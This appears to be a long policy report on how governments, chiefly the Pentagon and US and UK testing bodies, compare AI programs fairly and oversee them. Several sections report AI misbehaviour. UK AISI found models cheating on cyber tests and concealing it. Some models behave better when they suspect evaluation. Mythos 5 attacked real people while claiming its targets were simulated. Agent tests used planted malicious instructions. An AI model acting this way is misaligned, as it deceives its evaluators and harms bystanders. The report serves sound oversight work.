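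| Central analysis office (McNamara's analysts) | Costs and forces across the services | Yes, among programs with the same purpose | Only if the secretary accepts the advice |
| Board that can move money (Replicator's steering group) | Programs that members know about or put forward | Yes, if the programs have a common measure | Yes, within limits set by Congress |
| Independent test office (Operational Test and Evaluation) | Test plans and results for programs on its list | Sometimes, but it mostly judges one weapon at a time | It can reject a test plan but not cancel a weapon |
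| Outside expert panel (P5) | Open proposals and cost estimates in one field | Yes, in ranked order within a fixed budget | No |
| Merger (China's five groups) | Applications and projects in the merged programs | Yes, under shared rules | Yes, but applicants have fewer places to try again |

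## How can different AI programs be compared fairly?

A board that can move money between programs needs to know which is doing better. It usually relies on test scores, but a score measures a system only under the conditions of the test. If one ministry's team gives its system an hour for each task and another allows ten minutes, the gap between their scores depends partly on the time limit. A fair comparison requires testing the systems under the same conditions and checking whether the remaining gap is larger than chance would explain.

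### One model, three scores

In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean governments' AI safety institutes tested the same AI model and got different results. (The American institute later became CAISI.) This was the first joint exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how the institutes gave public sets of questions to Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download.

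One set, GSM8K, contains grade-school math problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore measured 89.9 percent accuracy, Britain 94.8 percent and the United States 96.4 percent. The testers then shared their code and read the model's answers together. They found that their software picked out the final answer in different ways, and that they had set different limits on how much the model could write. Once they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent.

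On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions the passage doesn't answer, the British scored the model at 73.3 out of 100, Singapore at 77.5 and the Americans at 82.7. The gap of more than nine points came from the testers' choices this time, not from a mistake. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving their instructions, while the others kept theirs basic. If each institute had tested a different model, an official reading the results might have concluded that the one the Americans tested was the best.

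### What has to stay the same

The most obvious requirement is that every system gets the same tasks. In the network's third joint exercise, described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), British, Australian and European Union testers gave two open models, Models E and F, two sets of hacking puzzles. In one comparison, Model E solved 67.5 percent of the easier set, Intercode, and Model F solved 56.5 percent. On the harder set, Cybench, they solved 10.5 and 8.2 percent. If F's developers had reported only Intercode and E's only Cybench, F would have seemed to score about five times as high as E, although E did better on both.

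The model also has to be the same one throughout. Developers often update a model without changing its name, and some hosting companies run compressed copies that may perform differently. Safeguards can also differ between versions. Suppose a company gives one office the public version of its model, which refuses to help with hacking, and gives another office a version that doesn't refuse. The first office learns what an ordinary user could get from the model, and the second learns what the model can do. Officials need both results, but they shouldn't compare one company's public version with another company's version without safeguards.

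The tools a model is given can affect how much text it processes to get a result, as well as its score. In the third exercise, the testers took away the models' tool for running Python programs. The models often got around this by running Python through another tool, and their scores fell only slightly. But on Intercode, the amount of text they processed rose about 13-fold for Model E and about 120-fold for Model F, which the scores alone would not show.

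Faulty test conditions can also hurt one system more than another. The instructions for one Intercode puzzle called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Signs of trouble with the test computer appeared in 40 percent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 percent of Model E's. The testers found these signs by searching for keywords, which cannot prove that the trouble caused the failures, so a reviewer should read some of the failed attempts before blaming the model.

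Testers limit computing effort by capping the tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model processes. In the third exercise, doubling the cap from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. Newer models can make better use of a high cap. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) kept the 2.5 million cap in its 2026 hacking tests to keep results comparable, although the cap lowered the models' success, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. A reviewer who wants to know how dangerous a model could be should also test it with a much higher cap.

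The number of attempts can change the comparison just as much. *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in UK AISI's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview's success rate per attempt was twice as high, but the gap nearly disappears if success means completing the attack at least once in ten independent attempts. A system with a 30 percent chance on each attempt has a 97 percent chance of doing that, and a system with a 60 percent chance is almost certain to. Counting at least one success makes sense for an attacker who can keep trying, but a soldier who relies on a system to recognize targets needs it to work the first time.

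The hardest condition to equalize is elicitation, the work testers do to draw out a model's abilities. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the same international network under its new name, recommends always scoring answers the same way but choosing instructions to suit the purpose. Identical instructions make sense if officials want to know how well each system responds to them, but may be unfair if officials want to know the most each system can do. Model E, for example, did worse when testers raised the setting that makes answers more random, while Model F hardly changed.

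In that case, the reviewer can instead put equal effort into each system. The same engineers might spend five days adjusting each system's instructions, using practice tasks that are not in the final test. NAAIMES also advises testers to record each change and its effect, so that others can judge whether the system was tested fairly.

### Who marks the answers?

The network's second exercise, which Singapore, Japan and the UK led in early 2025, examined whether results change with the language of the test, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The third exercise covered the same question for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Besides the hacking puzzles, testers gave two other models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks openly asked for help with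 fraud. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file containing a malicious instruction, such as to send the user's private data elsewhere. An agent passed if it handled the task safely. The larger model, A, passed about 46 percent of the time on average, and the smaller one, B, about 23 percent.

People and two AI models marked the results. Depending on the language, one AI judge disagreed with the people on 15 to 36 percent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 percent. The AI judges were usually more lenient, though both were stricter than people in Mandarin Chinese. A reviewer who used people to mark one program and an AI judge to mark another could easily mistake a difference in marking for a difference between the programs. Using one AI judge for both would help, but it might still mark one program's answers more accurately. NAAIMES therefore recommends checking automated marks against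 human judgments on a representative sample.

People also disagreed with one another, for instance about whether an agent could safely send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. The testers concluded that they should settle such cases before marking begins.

Even correct scores can be misleading. Model B did 8 points better in Farsi than in English on tasks about leaking sensitive information. The Canadian testers who studied the results suspected that the models were worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, and they expected safety to decline as the models' Farsi improved. A reviewer comparing two programs could likewise credit a system with being safer when it is only less capable.

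### Is a four-point lead real?

Suppose the Army and the Navy each build a system to find flaws in software, and a central reviewer tests them on 200 tasks. The Army's system solves 124, or 62 percent, and the Navy's solves 116, or 58 percent. The reviewer wants to know whether the Army's system would also lead on other tasks of the same kind.

The standard error measures how much a result typically varies from one random set of tasks to another. For a single score, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. That is about 3.4 points for the Army and 3.5 for the Navy. If each system took a different set of 200 tasks, the standard error of the gap would be √(3.4² + 3.5²), or about 4.9 points. Statisticians usually want a gap of about two standard errors before they take it seriously, so a 4-point lead would be weak evidence that one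 system is better.

Now suppose both systems took the same 200 tasks, with these results:

| | Navy solves it | Navy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Army solves it | 112 | 12 |
| Army fails | 4 | 72 |

The systems had the same result on 184 tasks, so the lead comes from the other 16, which split 12 to 4. The standard error of the gap is now √(16 − 8²/200)/200, or about 2.0 points, so the lead is about twice its standard error. With separate sets of tasks, the reviewer would have needed about 1,200 tasks for each system to measure the gap as precisely.

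The evidence is still not conclusive. If the two systems were equally good, each of the 16 tasks would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would happen about 8 percent of the time. The reviewer needs the result of every task to do this calculation, so programs that send only their total scores lose most of the benefit of taking the same test.

These figures assume that the tasks are independent. If the 200 tasks came from 40 pieces of software with five similar flaws in each, a system able to analyze one piece might find all five of its flaws. In the extreme case, the test would effectively contain only 40 independent tasks, and the standard error of a single score would rise from about 3.5 points to nearly 8.

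Repeating each task reduces the effect of a different kind of luck. In the third joint exercise, which gave the models ten attempts at each Intercode puzzle, Model E had both successes and failures on 49 percent of the puzzles and Model F on 57 percent, so a single run would have been a poor guide to those puzzles. The uncertainty fell over about the first five attempts and then leveled off. More attempts cannot make up for too few tasks, or for tasks that represent the real work badly.

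A large gap can also be unreliable when each model makes only a few attempts. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, a gap of 30 percentage points with a standard error of about 21. A reviewer could not be confident from this simulated attack alone that Claude Mythos Preview was better.

More elaborate statistics can separate the effects of several conditions at once. Seah and colleagues used HiBayES, a method from UK AISI that estimates how the chance of success depends on the model, the task and the test settings. It groups tasks by the set they came from and shares information between the models, which helps when there are few results for any one combination. The choice of puzzle set had the largest effect. Changing the instructions or removing a single tool had no clear effect. Model E tended to beat Model F, though their ranges of plausible values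 overlapped slightly.

Choosing a winner introduces another error. Suppose five programs have equally good systems, and each score has an independent standard error of 3.5 points. On average, the highest of the five scores will be about 4 points (1.16 standard errors) too high. If the board funds that program and tests it again on new tasks, its score will probably fall, and the board may wrongly conclude that the program has got worse.

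Giving all five systems the same tasks reduces this bias, because an easy set of tasks raises every score. If the gap between any two systems has a standard error of 2 points, as in the Army and Navy example, the winner will look only about 1.6 points too good. The board can remove the bias by testing the winner on new tasks and using only the new score. If a team tries five sets of instructions and reports the best result, the board should retest that set in the same way.

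### Hidden tasks and a neutral host

A score also loses its meaning if a system has already seen the answers. The intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, avoided this problem in a forecasting competition that began in 2011. It paid five teams to forecast the same world events and scored them by how far their probabilities were from what happened. No team could look up the answers because the events had not happened yet. After two years, the Good Judgment Project was so far ahead that IARPA stopped funding the other teams. IARPA could see all the programs, compare them on one scale and act on the result, which few of the bodies in earlier cases could do.

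Most AI tests need someone to keep the answers secret. In July 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform for this purpose. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), organizations can supply private data and a task, and developers submit models. NIST runs the tests in a closed environment and scores every model on a given task the same way. It plans to publish the results by model name, with measures of uncertainty.

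The platform began with three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. It had results from only one model, so it could not yet compare models, but NIST hopes eventually to offer hundreds of tasks. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar results on new data or tasks. Participation is voluntary, so developers who expect a poor score can decline to take part. The road map covers nothing more restricted than sensitive unclassified data, so the Pentagon would need another host to compare its classified programs.

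A test run by a neutral host still becomes less reliable with repeated use. A developer that submits fifty versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest score is partly selecting for luck, even if it never sees a question. The host could limit the number of submissions and save some tasks for a final test.

### When the programs have different goals

Two programs may use similar technology but need different tests. An artillery crew may want a system that finds every vehicle in a drone image, while a pilot may care more about avoiding false alarms. A single score would favor whichever program's goal it matched.

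According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), NIST's draft "TEVV-Athlon" framework has organizations choose a set of events to suit their own objectives instead of relying on a single standard test. This should make each program's test more useful but would make programs harder to compare. A central reviewer could require the same few events of every program and let each add its own.

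### Training for the test, and cheating on it

Even when the questions are hidden, developers can prepare for the kind they expect. NAAIMES notes that training on a test's format, and not just its contents, can raise a system's score above what it would achieve on unfamiliar material. A system trained on thousands of puzzles like those in Intercode might do well on that test and still be poor at finding flaws in real software. The reviewer can look for this by adding tasks of a new type and seeing which system's score falls most.

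Systems can also break the rules during a test. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that UK AISI ran five leading models through 475 test runs each, and all five tried to cheat. Some looked up answers online or tried to get around network restrictions. UK AISI treats its counts as minimums because its monitoring software may have missed some attempts.

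More capable models did not cheat more often, so cheating could change the order of a ranking instead of raising every score by the same amount. Asking the models whether they had cheated was little help, since they admitted to wrongdoing less than half the time. UK AISI instead combines automated monitoring with people who read the records. A central reviewer would need the full record of each run to do the same, which is another reason not to accept scores alone from programs.

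### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave better when it suspects that someone is testing it, and testers may be losing some of their ways to notice this. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening in the models the institute tests before release. The technical report behind this work, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

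Anthropic has tried to measure how often its models' awareness of being tested affects what they do. In audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, it linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

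Without that estimate, a reviewer can misjudge which of two models is safer. Suppose both would misbehave in 10 percent of real cases, but one never suspects a test, while the other recognizes half of its tests and behaves perfectly in those. The reviewer would measure 10 percent for the first and 5 percent for the second, and would wrongly conclude that the second is twice as safe, even after giving both models the same tasks.

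Testers can try to make their tasks harder to recognize as tests. They can also run each task in a realistic version and an obviously artificial one, and see whether the model behaves differently. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the safety score, but a small one would be only weak reassurance, because the model might have recognized both versions as tests.

The opposite mistake is to excuse bad behavior because the model thought nothing was real. During a UK AISI hacking test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often decided its targets were simulated but gave invalid reasons. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking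 would harm real people. The paper advises testers to count such behavior as important evidence of a problem, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

### Separate scores and expert judgment

A single ranking works well when programs do the same job and one score covers most of what matters. Otherwise, the reviewer should keep the scores separate. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the security company Gray Swan does this with 17 criteria. In the reported results, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of gaming its tests, at 0.8 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was among the hardest to manipulate with malicious instructions, which succeeded 2.3 percent of the time. Averaging the two rates would hide the difference between these risks.

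If one system is better on every score, the reviewer can prefer it without deciding how much each score matters. The choice is harder when each system is better on some scores. Suppose the Army's system finds 62 percent of flaws but raises 30 false alarms a day, while the Navy's finds 58 percent and raises 10. If staff need an hour to check each alarm, the Army's system takes 20 more hours of their time a day. Whether finding the extra flaws is worth that time depends on how much damage they could do, which the people who run the software can judge better than a statistician. The reviewer should ask them before they know which system their answer would favor.

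Expert judgment is also necessary when a decision depends on how a program might develop. In 1942, the Lewis committee could compare the routes to bomb material by a common measure, but Conant still had reason to argue for the electromagnetic plant because it might produce enough uranium sooner. Similarly, a test of today's AI systems would not show which one will improve most with another year of funding.

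Experts can influence one another, so each should write down a judgment before the group meets. The joint testers similarly left the AI judges' verdicts off the human markers' sheets. If the experts disagree and a new test leaves two systems within the margin of error, the reviewer should report a tie. The board can then choose between them on cost or keep both programs until a better test is ready.

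## How does the Pentagon oversee its own AI programs?

In December 2025, Congress required the Pentagon to write a common framework for assessing its AI models. A few weeks later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to rank many of its AI projects every month. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, Cameron Stanley, is responsible for both. In November 2026, the department renamed Stanley's office the Super Intelligence Office but said its mission had not changed, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

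### An unfinished list

In 2022, GAO found that the Pentagon's inventory of its AI work left out classified activities and that there was no full plan for completing it. The department also had not settled which offices were responsible for what when they collaborated on AI. GAO wanted to avoid "a fragmented approach that could lead to unnecessary duplication and overlap," as quoted in HS Today's *‘Critical Oversight, Resources, and Provisions’ Needed for DoD Acquisitions*.

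The Defense Department has made progress on its AI inventory. After an October 2023 executive order, the White House budget office asked for a plan to track AI investments, and the department supplied one with milestones and completion dates. GAO then closed its recommendation, but it had only asked for a plan, so the inventory may still be incomplete.

The department has had more trouble settling who is responsible for what. In late 2024, the DoD Inspector General found that other offices still lacked a clear definition of the AI officer's role because two founding documents were late. The department issued a charter for the AI officer's office that November, but it moved the office in August 2025 and had to start revising the charter. In August 2026, officials told GAO they expected to finish the charter and the guidance on other offices' roles by April 2027, five years after GAO asked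 for that guidance.

The move also put the AI officer one level lower. The officer used to report directly to the deputy secretary, GAO notes, but now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, whose office cannot certify the military services' budgets.

### The assessment team

Congress set out its oversight framework in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), part of the annual defense policy law. The section requires the defense secretary to set up a team led by the AI officer. Its members include the AI and information technology chiefs of the services and the combatant commands (the headquarters that run military operations), and the services' senior buying officials. The section does not list the director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose staff Hegseth cut in 2025, though the secretary can add other offices.

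The team has to write a standard framework for assessing the models the department already uses. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements. The team also has to write guidelines for evaluating future models, decide how demanding assessments should be for uses with different risks, and design a process for approving new uses.

| Deadline | What the law requires |
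|---|---|
| June 1, 2026 | The secretary sets up the team |
| January 1, 2027 | The secretary names "functional leads," organizations able to set assessment standards in particular fields |
| June 1, 2027 | The team finishes the framework |
| January 1, 2028 | The secretary finishes assessing all major AI systems |
| June 30, 2030 | The secretary chooses an office to take over the team's duties |
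| December 31, 2030 | The team ends |

It is unclear whether the department set up the team on time. The law requires the department to brief the congressional defense committees within 30 days of completing each of the first four steps, but does not require it to inform the public.

A "major" system must have at least 500 users in the department each year and support military operations or the department's other work. It must also be part of, or materially affect, an information system that could cause serious harm if its security failed. The definition excludes systems used only for research or testing. A personnel system with 20,000 users could therefore need an assessment, while a targeting system with 60 users would not.

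In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) warn that some of the most powerful systems may have few users, and that the law leaves it unclear how the department will assess them. Excluding research systems also limits what the assessments can save, since the savings in Nelson's fighter example came from comparing prototypes early. Under Section 1533, the department could finish two similar AI systems and put both into use before it had to assess either one. The team's guidelines for future models could require an earlier check, but the law does not say they must.

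### A committee for future AI

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) also requires the department to set up a more senior body by April 1, 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, as they led the Replicator steering group. Its members include the comptroller, several under secretaries and the second-ranking officers of the services.

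Congress directed the officials on this committee to plan for AI more advanced than any that exists, including artificial general intelligence, and to study how adversaries might use it. Together they have enough authority to move money among programs, but the law does not require them to compare those programs. Their strategy must include measurable goals to guide budget decisions, which could eventually help someone make that comparison.

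The committee must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by January 31, 2027. It ends on December 31, 2027. Basumallik and colleagues calculate that it may meet only three or four times before the report is due, and note that Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own. Busy members might then leave the work to subordinates who cannot settle disagreements between the services.

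Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth in March 2026 for a staff briefing on the department's plans for the committee. *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026) includes among his suggested topics how far Chinese AI lags behind American AI and how to detect secret AI development. Basumallik and colleagues found no public evidence by June 30 that the committee existed, and none seems to have appeared since. The department does not have to announce the committee, so it may be meeting privately.

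### Seven projects and a monthly ranking

Hegseth named seven "Pace-Setting Projects" in his strategy memo of January 9, 2026 (Department of War, 2026). The Defense Department now also calls itself the Department of War.

| Project | Aim |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Have military units and technology companies find and test new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes |
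| Ender's Foundry | Improve simulations that use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons within hours instead of years |
| Project Grant | Make deterrence more active and its results easier to interpret |
| GenAI.mil | Give commercial AI models to the department's three million personnel |
| Enterprise Agents | Work out how to build and deploy AI agents for administrative work |

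Each project has one leader, who must show progress every month to the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research and engineering. Hegseth wanted users to demonstrate each project within six months.

The seven programs have such different aims that they are hardly parallel. A monthly report could show, for example, that GenAI.mil is ahead of schedule and Open Arsenal is behind, but not which is the better use of money. Agent Network and Enterprise Agents are the most likely to overlap, since both build AI agents.

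In the memo, Hegseth also told every military department, combatant command and defense agency to choose at least three projects to follow the first seven. The three military departments and the 11 combatant commands that existed then would supply at least 42, not counting the agencies. The AI officer must "track and rank" these projects by speed and impact, along with work in the department's priority technologies and special initiatives described in classified annexes. The ranking should therefore cover some of the secret work that the 2022 inventory missed, although special access rules may still limit who can read the details.

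The AI officer also has unusual power to get information. The memo authorizes the officer to order the release of any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose, a power Gaylord Christle did not have over the A-12's cost reports. An office that refuses the officer's request has seven days to justify the refusal to the under secretary, who can take the matter to the deputy secretary.

### Rules from one order, rankings from another

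The assessment team can set rules for comparing projects, but the law does not require it to rank them or give it power to fund or stop them. The comparison most likely to affect funding comes from the memo, in which Hegseth wrote that decisions about future funding and which systems to retire should depend mainly on how much a system is used and how much it helps the mission.

These two measures can rank programs differently. Suppose 10,000 staff use a writing assistant that saves each of them two minutes a week, and 100 analysts use an image tool that saves each of them five hours. The assistant has 100 times as many users but saves about 333 hours a week, compared with 500 for the image tool. Neither measure shows how often the tools make mistakes, but the assessment framework could provide that kind of evidence.

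The framework would be most useful if it made the services accept the same evidence. Courtney, a Navy officer, writes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026) that each service's testers now decide for themselves how many tests are enough and which statistical methods to accept. If the Navy wanted to adapt for its ship turbines an Air Force system that predicts engine failures, its testers would not even have to read the Air Force's results. Courtney also warns that the Army may build redundant systems because the offices that manage its vehicles and aircraft tend to develop AI separately.

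Even with a framework, the results may not be comparable. The law requires the team to vary assessments by risk, and the functional leads may set different standards in different fields. Suppose the Army uses its flaw-finding system on weapons software and the Navy uses its own on payroll software. The Army's system might be tested on 200 difficult tasks and the Navy's on 50 easy ones. Both assessments could suit the risks, but a reviewer could not use them to tell which system was better unless the team also gave both systems some of the same tasks.

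Stanley leads the team that writes the assessment rules, but his office also carries out some of the work being assessed. It runs the Maven Smart System, and the CDAO website lists his deputy as overseeing the Pace-Setting Projects. This gives him detailed knowledge of the projects, but a poor result would reflect badly on his own office. Someone outside the office should probably check at least the assessments of the office's own systems.

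### Thirty days to deploy a model

Hegseth wants the newest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release and made this a primary criterion for buying them. Courtney reports that the military services routinely take three to six months or longer to authorize software for their networks. Authorization is mainly a security check and is separate from the new assessments, but the time it takes shows how far the department's usual pace is from the 30-day target.

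Suppose a company releases a new model every three months and the department deploys each one 30 days after its release. If a full assessment takes five months from release, each assessment will finish a month after the department has replaced the model.

The department could avoid this by preparing a standard set of tests in advance, running the most important ones within the 30 days, and finishing the rest while the model is in limited use. Section 1533 allows for such a plan, because it requires the framework to include time periods for validating models and lists rapid development and procurement among the team's purposes. GAO also argues that responsible practices help the department adopt AI faster.

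The memo, however, prioritizes speed. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. In a speech described in the Department of War's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he listed testing among the barriers the department would now treat as operational risks.

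The board cannot cancel the assessments, because Congress required them by law. But Congress did not specify the tests or set passing scores, so the board might be able to waive particular tests that the department wrote for itself. Whether it does will depend largely on how the team words the framework and whether Congress asks about waivers.

The department has been working toward the memo's 30-day target since January 2026, but the framework required by the law is not due until June 2027. So for at least 17 months, the department can deploy new models without a common framework for judging them.

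Stanley's office may also lack the staff for careful assessment. Its Responsible AI Division had filled only three of ten authorized positions in February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The division's working council, where offices discuss problems with using AI responsibly, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during the gap. GAO thought the council was at risk of lapsing again because it still had no charter.

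GAO also surveyed officials working on ten AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in real operations, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the systems after deployment (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). Some projects were at an early stage, and ten projects cannot represent all of the department's AI work. But a central reviewer comparing these systems in use would have no continuing record for some of them unless the department arranged one.

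### Several suppliers

On May 1, 2026, the department announced agreements to put technology from eight companies on its classified networks. In a July letter to Hegseth, Warren (2026) lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some of these companies are better known for chips or cloud computing, so the list does not represent eight rival models. Reflection had not yet publicly released a model.

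A month later, President Trump signed national security memorandum NSPM-11, which made buying from several suppliers a wider policy. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet*, the memorandum replaced a Biden-era one that Trump's administration blamed for dangerous dependence on single vendors. The new memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable or change a system that troops depend on.

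A recent dispute with Anthropic gave the department reason to worry about relying on one company. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for certain surveillance and autonomous weapons tasks, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. According to Financial Express' *What is Autowarcom?*, a judge ruled in August that the administration had illegally retaliated against Anthropic. With several suppliers, the department can keep working when it has a dispute with one. Having several suppliers gives less protection against technical mistakes, because different companies' models often make the same ones.

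Having several models also makes comparison more important, since someone has to choose which one to use for each task. Warren asked Hegseth how the department chooses and what tests it runs to compare the accuracy of different companies' models. The department could be running such tests on classified networks, but the public evidence it offered for its progress was about usage, with more than 1.3 million personnel reported to have used its AI platform in five months.

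NSPM-11 may also complicate the assessment team's work. It gave the department and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October 2026, to revise their buying processes so they could quickly adopt advanced models from several vendors. Basumallik and colleagues could not tell how officials would coordinate these revisions with the team's guidelines for future models. The memorandum also directs a government committee on national security systems and the White House budget office to issue their own AI governance policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The team may therefore have to fit its framework around rules other bodies have already written.

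The department can save time by using other agencies' tests, and Section 1533 requires the framework to include procedures for this. However, the department may not follow an unfavorable finding. In March, Warren (2026) objected to the department's reported decision to give xAI, now part of SpaceX, access to classified systems despite concerns at the National Security Agency and another federal agency. Officials may have had good reasons to proceed, but outsiders cannot weigh them against the classified review that the National Security Agency had reportedly conducted.

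### The intelligence agencies

Congress chose a less centralized arrangement for the intelligence agencies. Under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602 ("Artificial intelligence development and usage by intelligence community")* (2025), the head of each agency must track and evaluate the AI that the agency has built or bought. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), Section 6603 requires policies for testing standards that cover common uses of AI. Both sections list the same eight qualities, including efficacy, safety and lawfulness.

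The agencies would therefore measure their own systems against similar standards, but Section 6602 does not require them to send the results to a central reviewer. Even if they did, shared standards would not guarantee comparable scores, as the safety institutes' first joint exercise showed.

Section 6602 addresses duplication more directly. By December 18, 2026, the intelligence community's chief information officer must identify commonly used AI systems that other agencies could reuse with little change. Each agency must then adopt a policy to promote sharing the code and models, as far as this is practical and protects intelligence sources and methods.

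Suppose three agencies have each built a system to translate intercepted messages. The information officer might find that one would suit all three, and the other two agencies could stop paying to maintain theirs. But the officer needs to know which system translates best, and each agency's evaluation may favor its own. An agency could also decline to share its system because the training data would reveal how it intercepts messages. The arrangement protects secrets better than a central file of every system would, but it is likely to miss duplicates among the most secret systems.

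Both arrangements give the people who run the programs a lot of discretion. The Pentagon has a common framework, a deadline for assessing major systems and a monthly ranking that senior officials can act on. The intelligence agencies have a more specific duty to look for systems they can share, and Section 1533 contains no such duty.

### What the public cannot see

In July 2026, Warren complained that the department had not released the terms of the eight agreements beyond saying that they allow "lawful operational use." She asked whether all eight companies had accepted the same language. Different terms could make comparisons unfair, because a model might look worse than a less restricted rival if its company limited how the department could use or test it.

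The memo requires monthly progress reports and rankings but does not require the department to publish them, and its annex is classified. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the department has moved money away from a slow project or found two projects doing the same work.

Officials have been more willing to publish figures on use. In September 2026, Stanley said that up to 2 million people a week were using GenAI.mil, compared with perhaps 80,000 who had used AI across the department before its launch, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. These figures are strong evidence that staff adopted the technology quickly, but they do not show which of the available models gives the most accurate answers.

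The public may learn a little more from the steering committee's report, because the law requires the department to publish the unclassified part. But the report covers future AI, so it doesn't have to include the ranking of current projects. The defense committees in Congress could ask for several months of rankings and test results, and check whether the projects that rose in the rankings also performed better.

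## Who compares frontier models for governments?

In the United States, the two main federal testers of private companies' frontier models are CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, and the National Security Agency (NSA). There is no public evidence that either of them, or anyone else, receives all the results. Officials can usually see a model before its release only if the developer agrees. Since October 2026, a White House task force has been trying to coordinate the government's work on AI. Britain relies mainly on one institute.

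### The Commerce Department's testers

By May 2026, CAISI had testing agreements with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed first, under President Biden. The Congressional Research Service notes that their agreements gave NIST, which houses CAISI, access to major new models before and after release, but had no provision for informing the public about the tests. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026).

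Developers often give CAISI a version of a model with few or no safeguards. Their agreements with CAISI also allow tests in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). A Commerce Department engineer may know how to bring out a model's full abilities but not which of its answers about a virus would help someone make a weapon. If a biologist from another agency can read those answers under the same agreement, the company deals with only one office, and both experts judge the same version of the model. It is unclear whether the taskforce keeps a joint record of what its members find.

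CAISI compared some rival models. According to the Hindustan Times, CAISI's public reports covered models' relative performance, and these reports were probably the closest thing the US government had to a public ranking of frontier models. CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations does not show how often it gave rival models the same test.

Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said the center lacked the staff and computers that large technology companies can devote to rigorous testing (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). She thought the new agreements could help by bringing in more resources.

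Accounts of the US center's budget differ. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer gives about $15 million for 2026 and says the British institute gets almost six times as much. The higher figure includes half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, because the center is spreading the loan over two years. The two accounts imply similar British budgets, about $80 million and almost $90 million.

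### A classified benchmark

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, after a long argument inside his administration. Anthropic had revealed that its Mythos model was very good at finding weaknesses in computer networks, and some officials wanted to examine such models before their release. Trump had planned to sign the order in May but called off the ceremony because he worried the order would hurt American companies competing with China. The final order gives the government up to 30 days with each model, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*.

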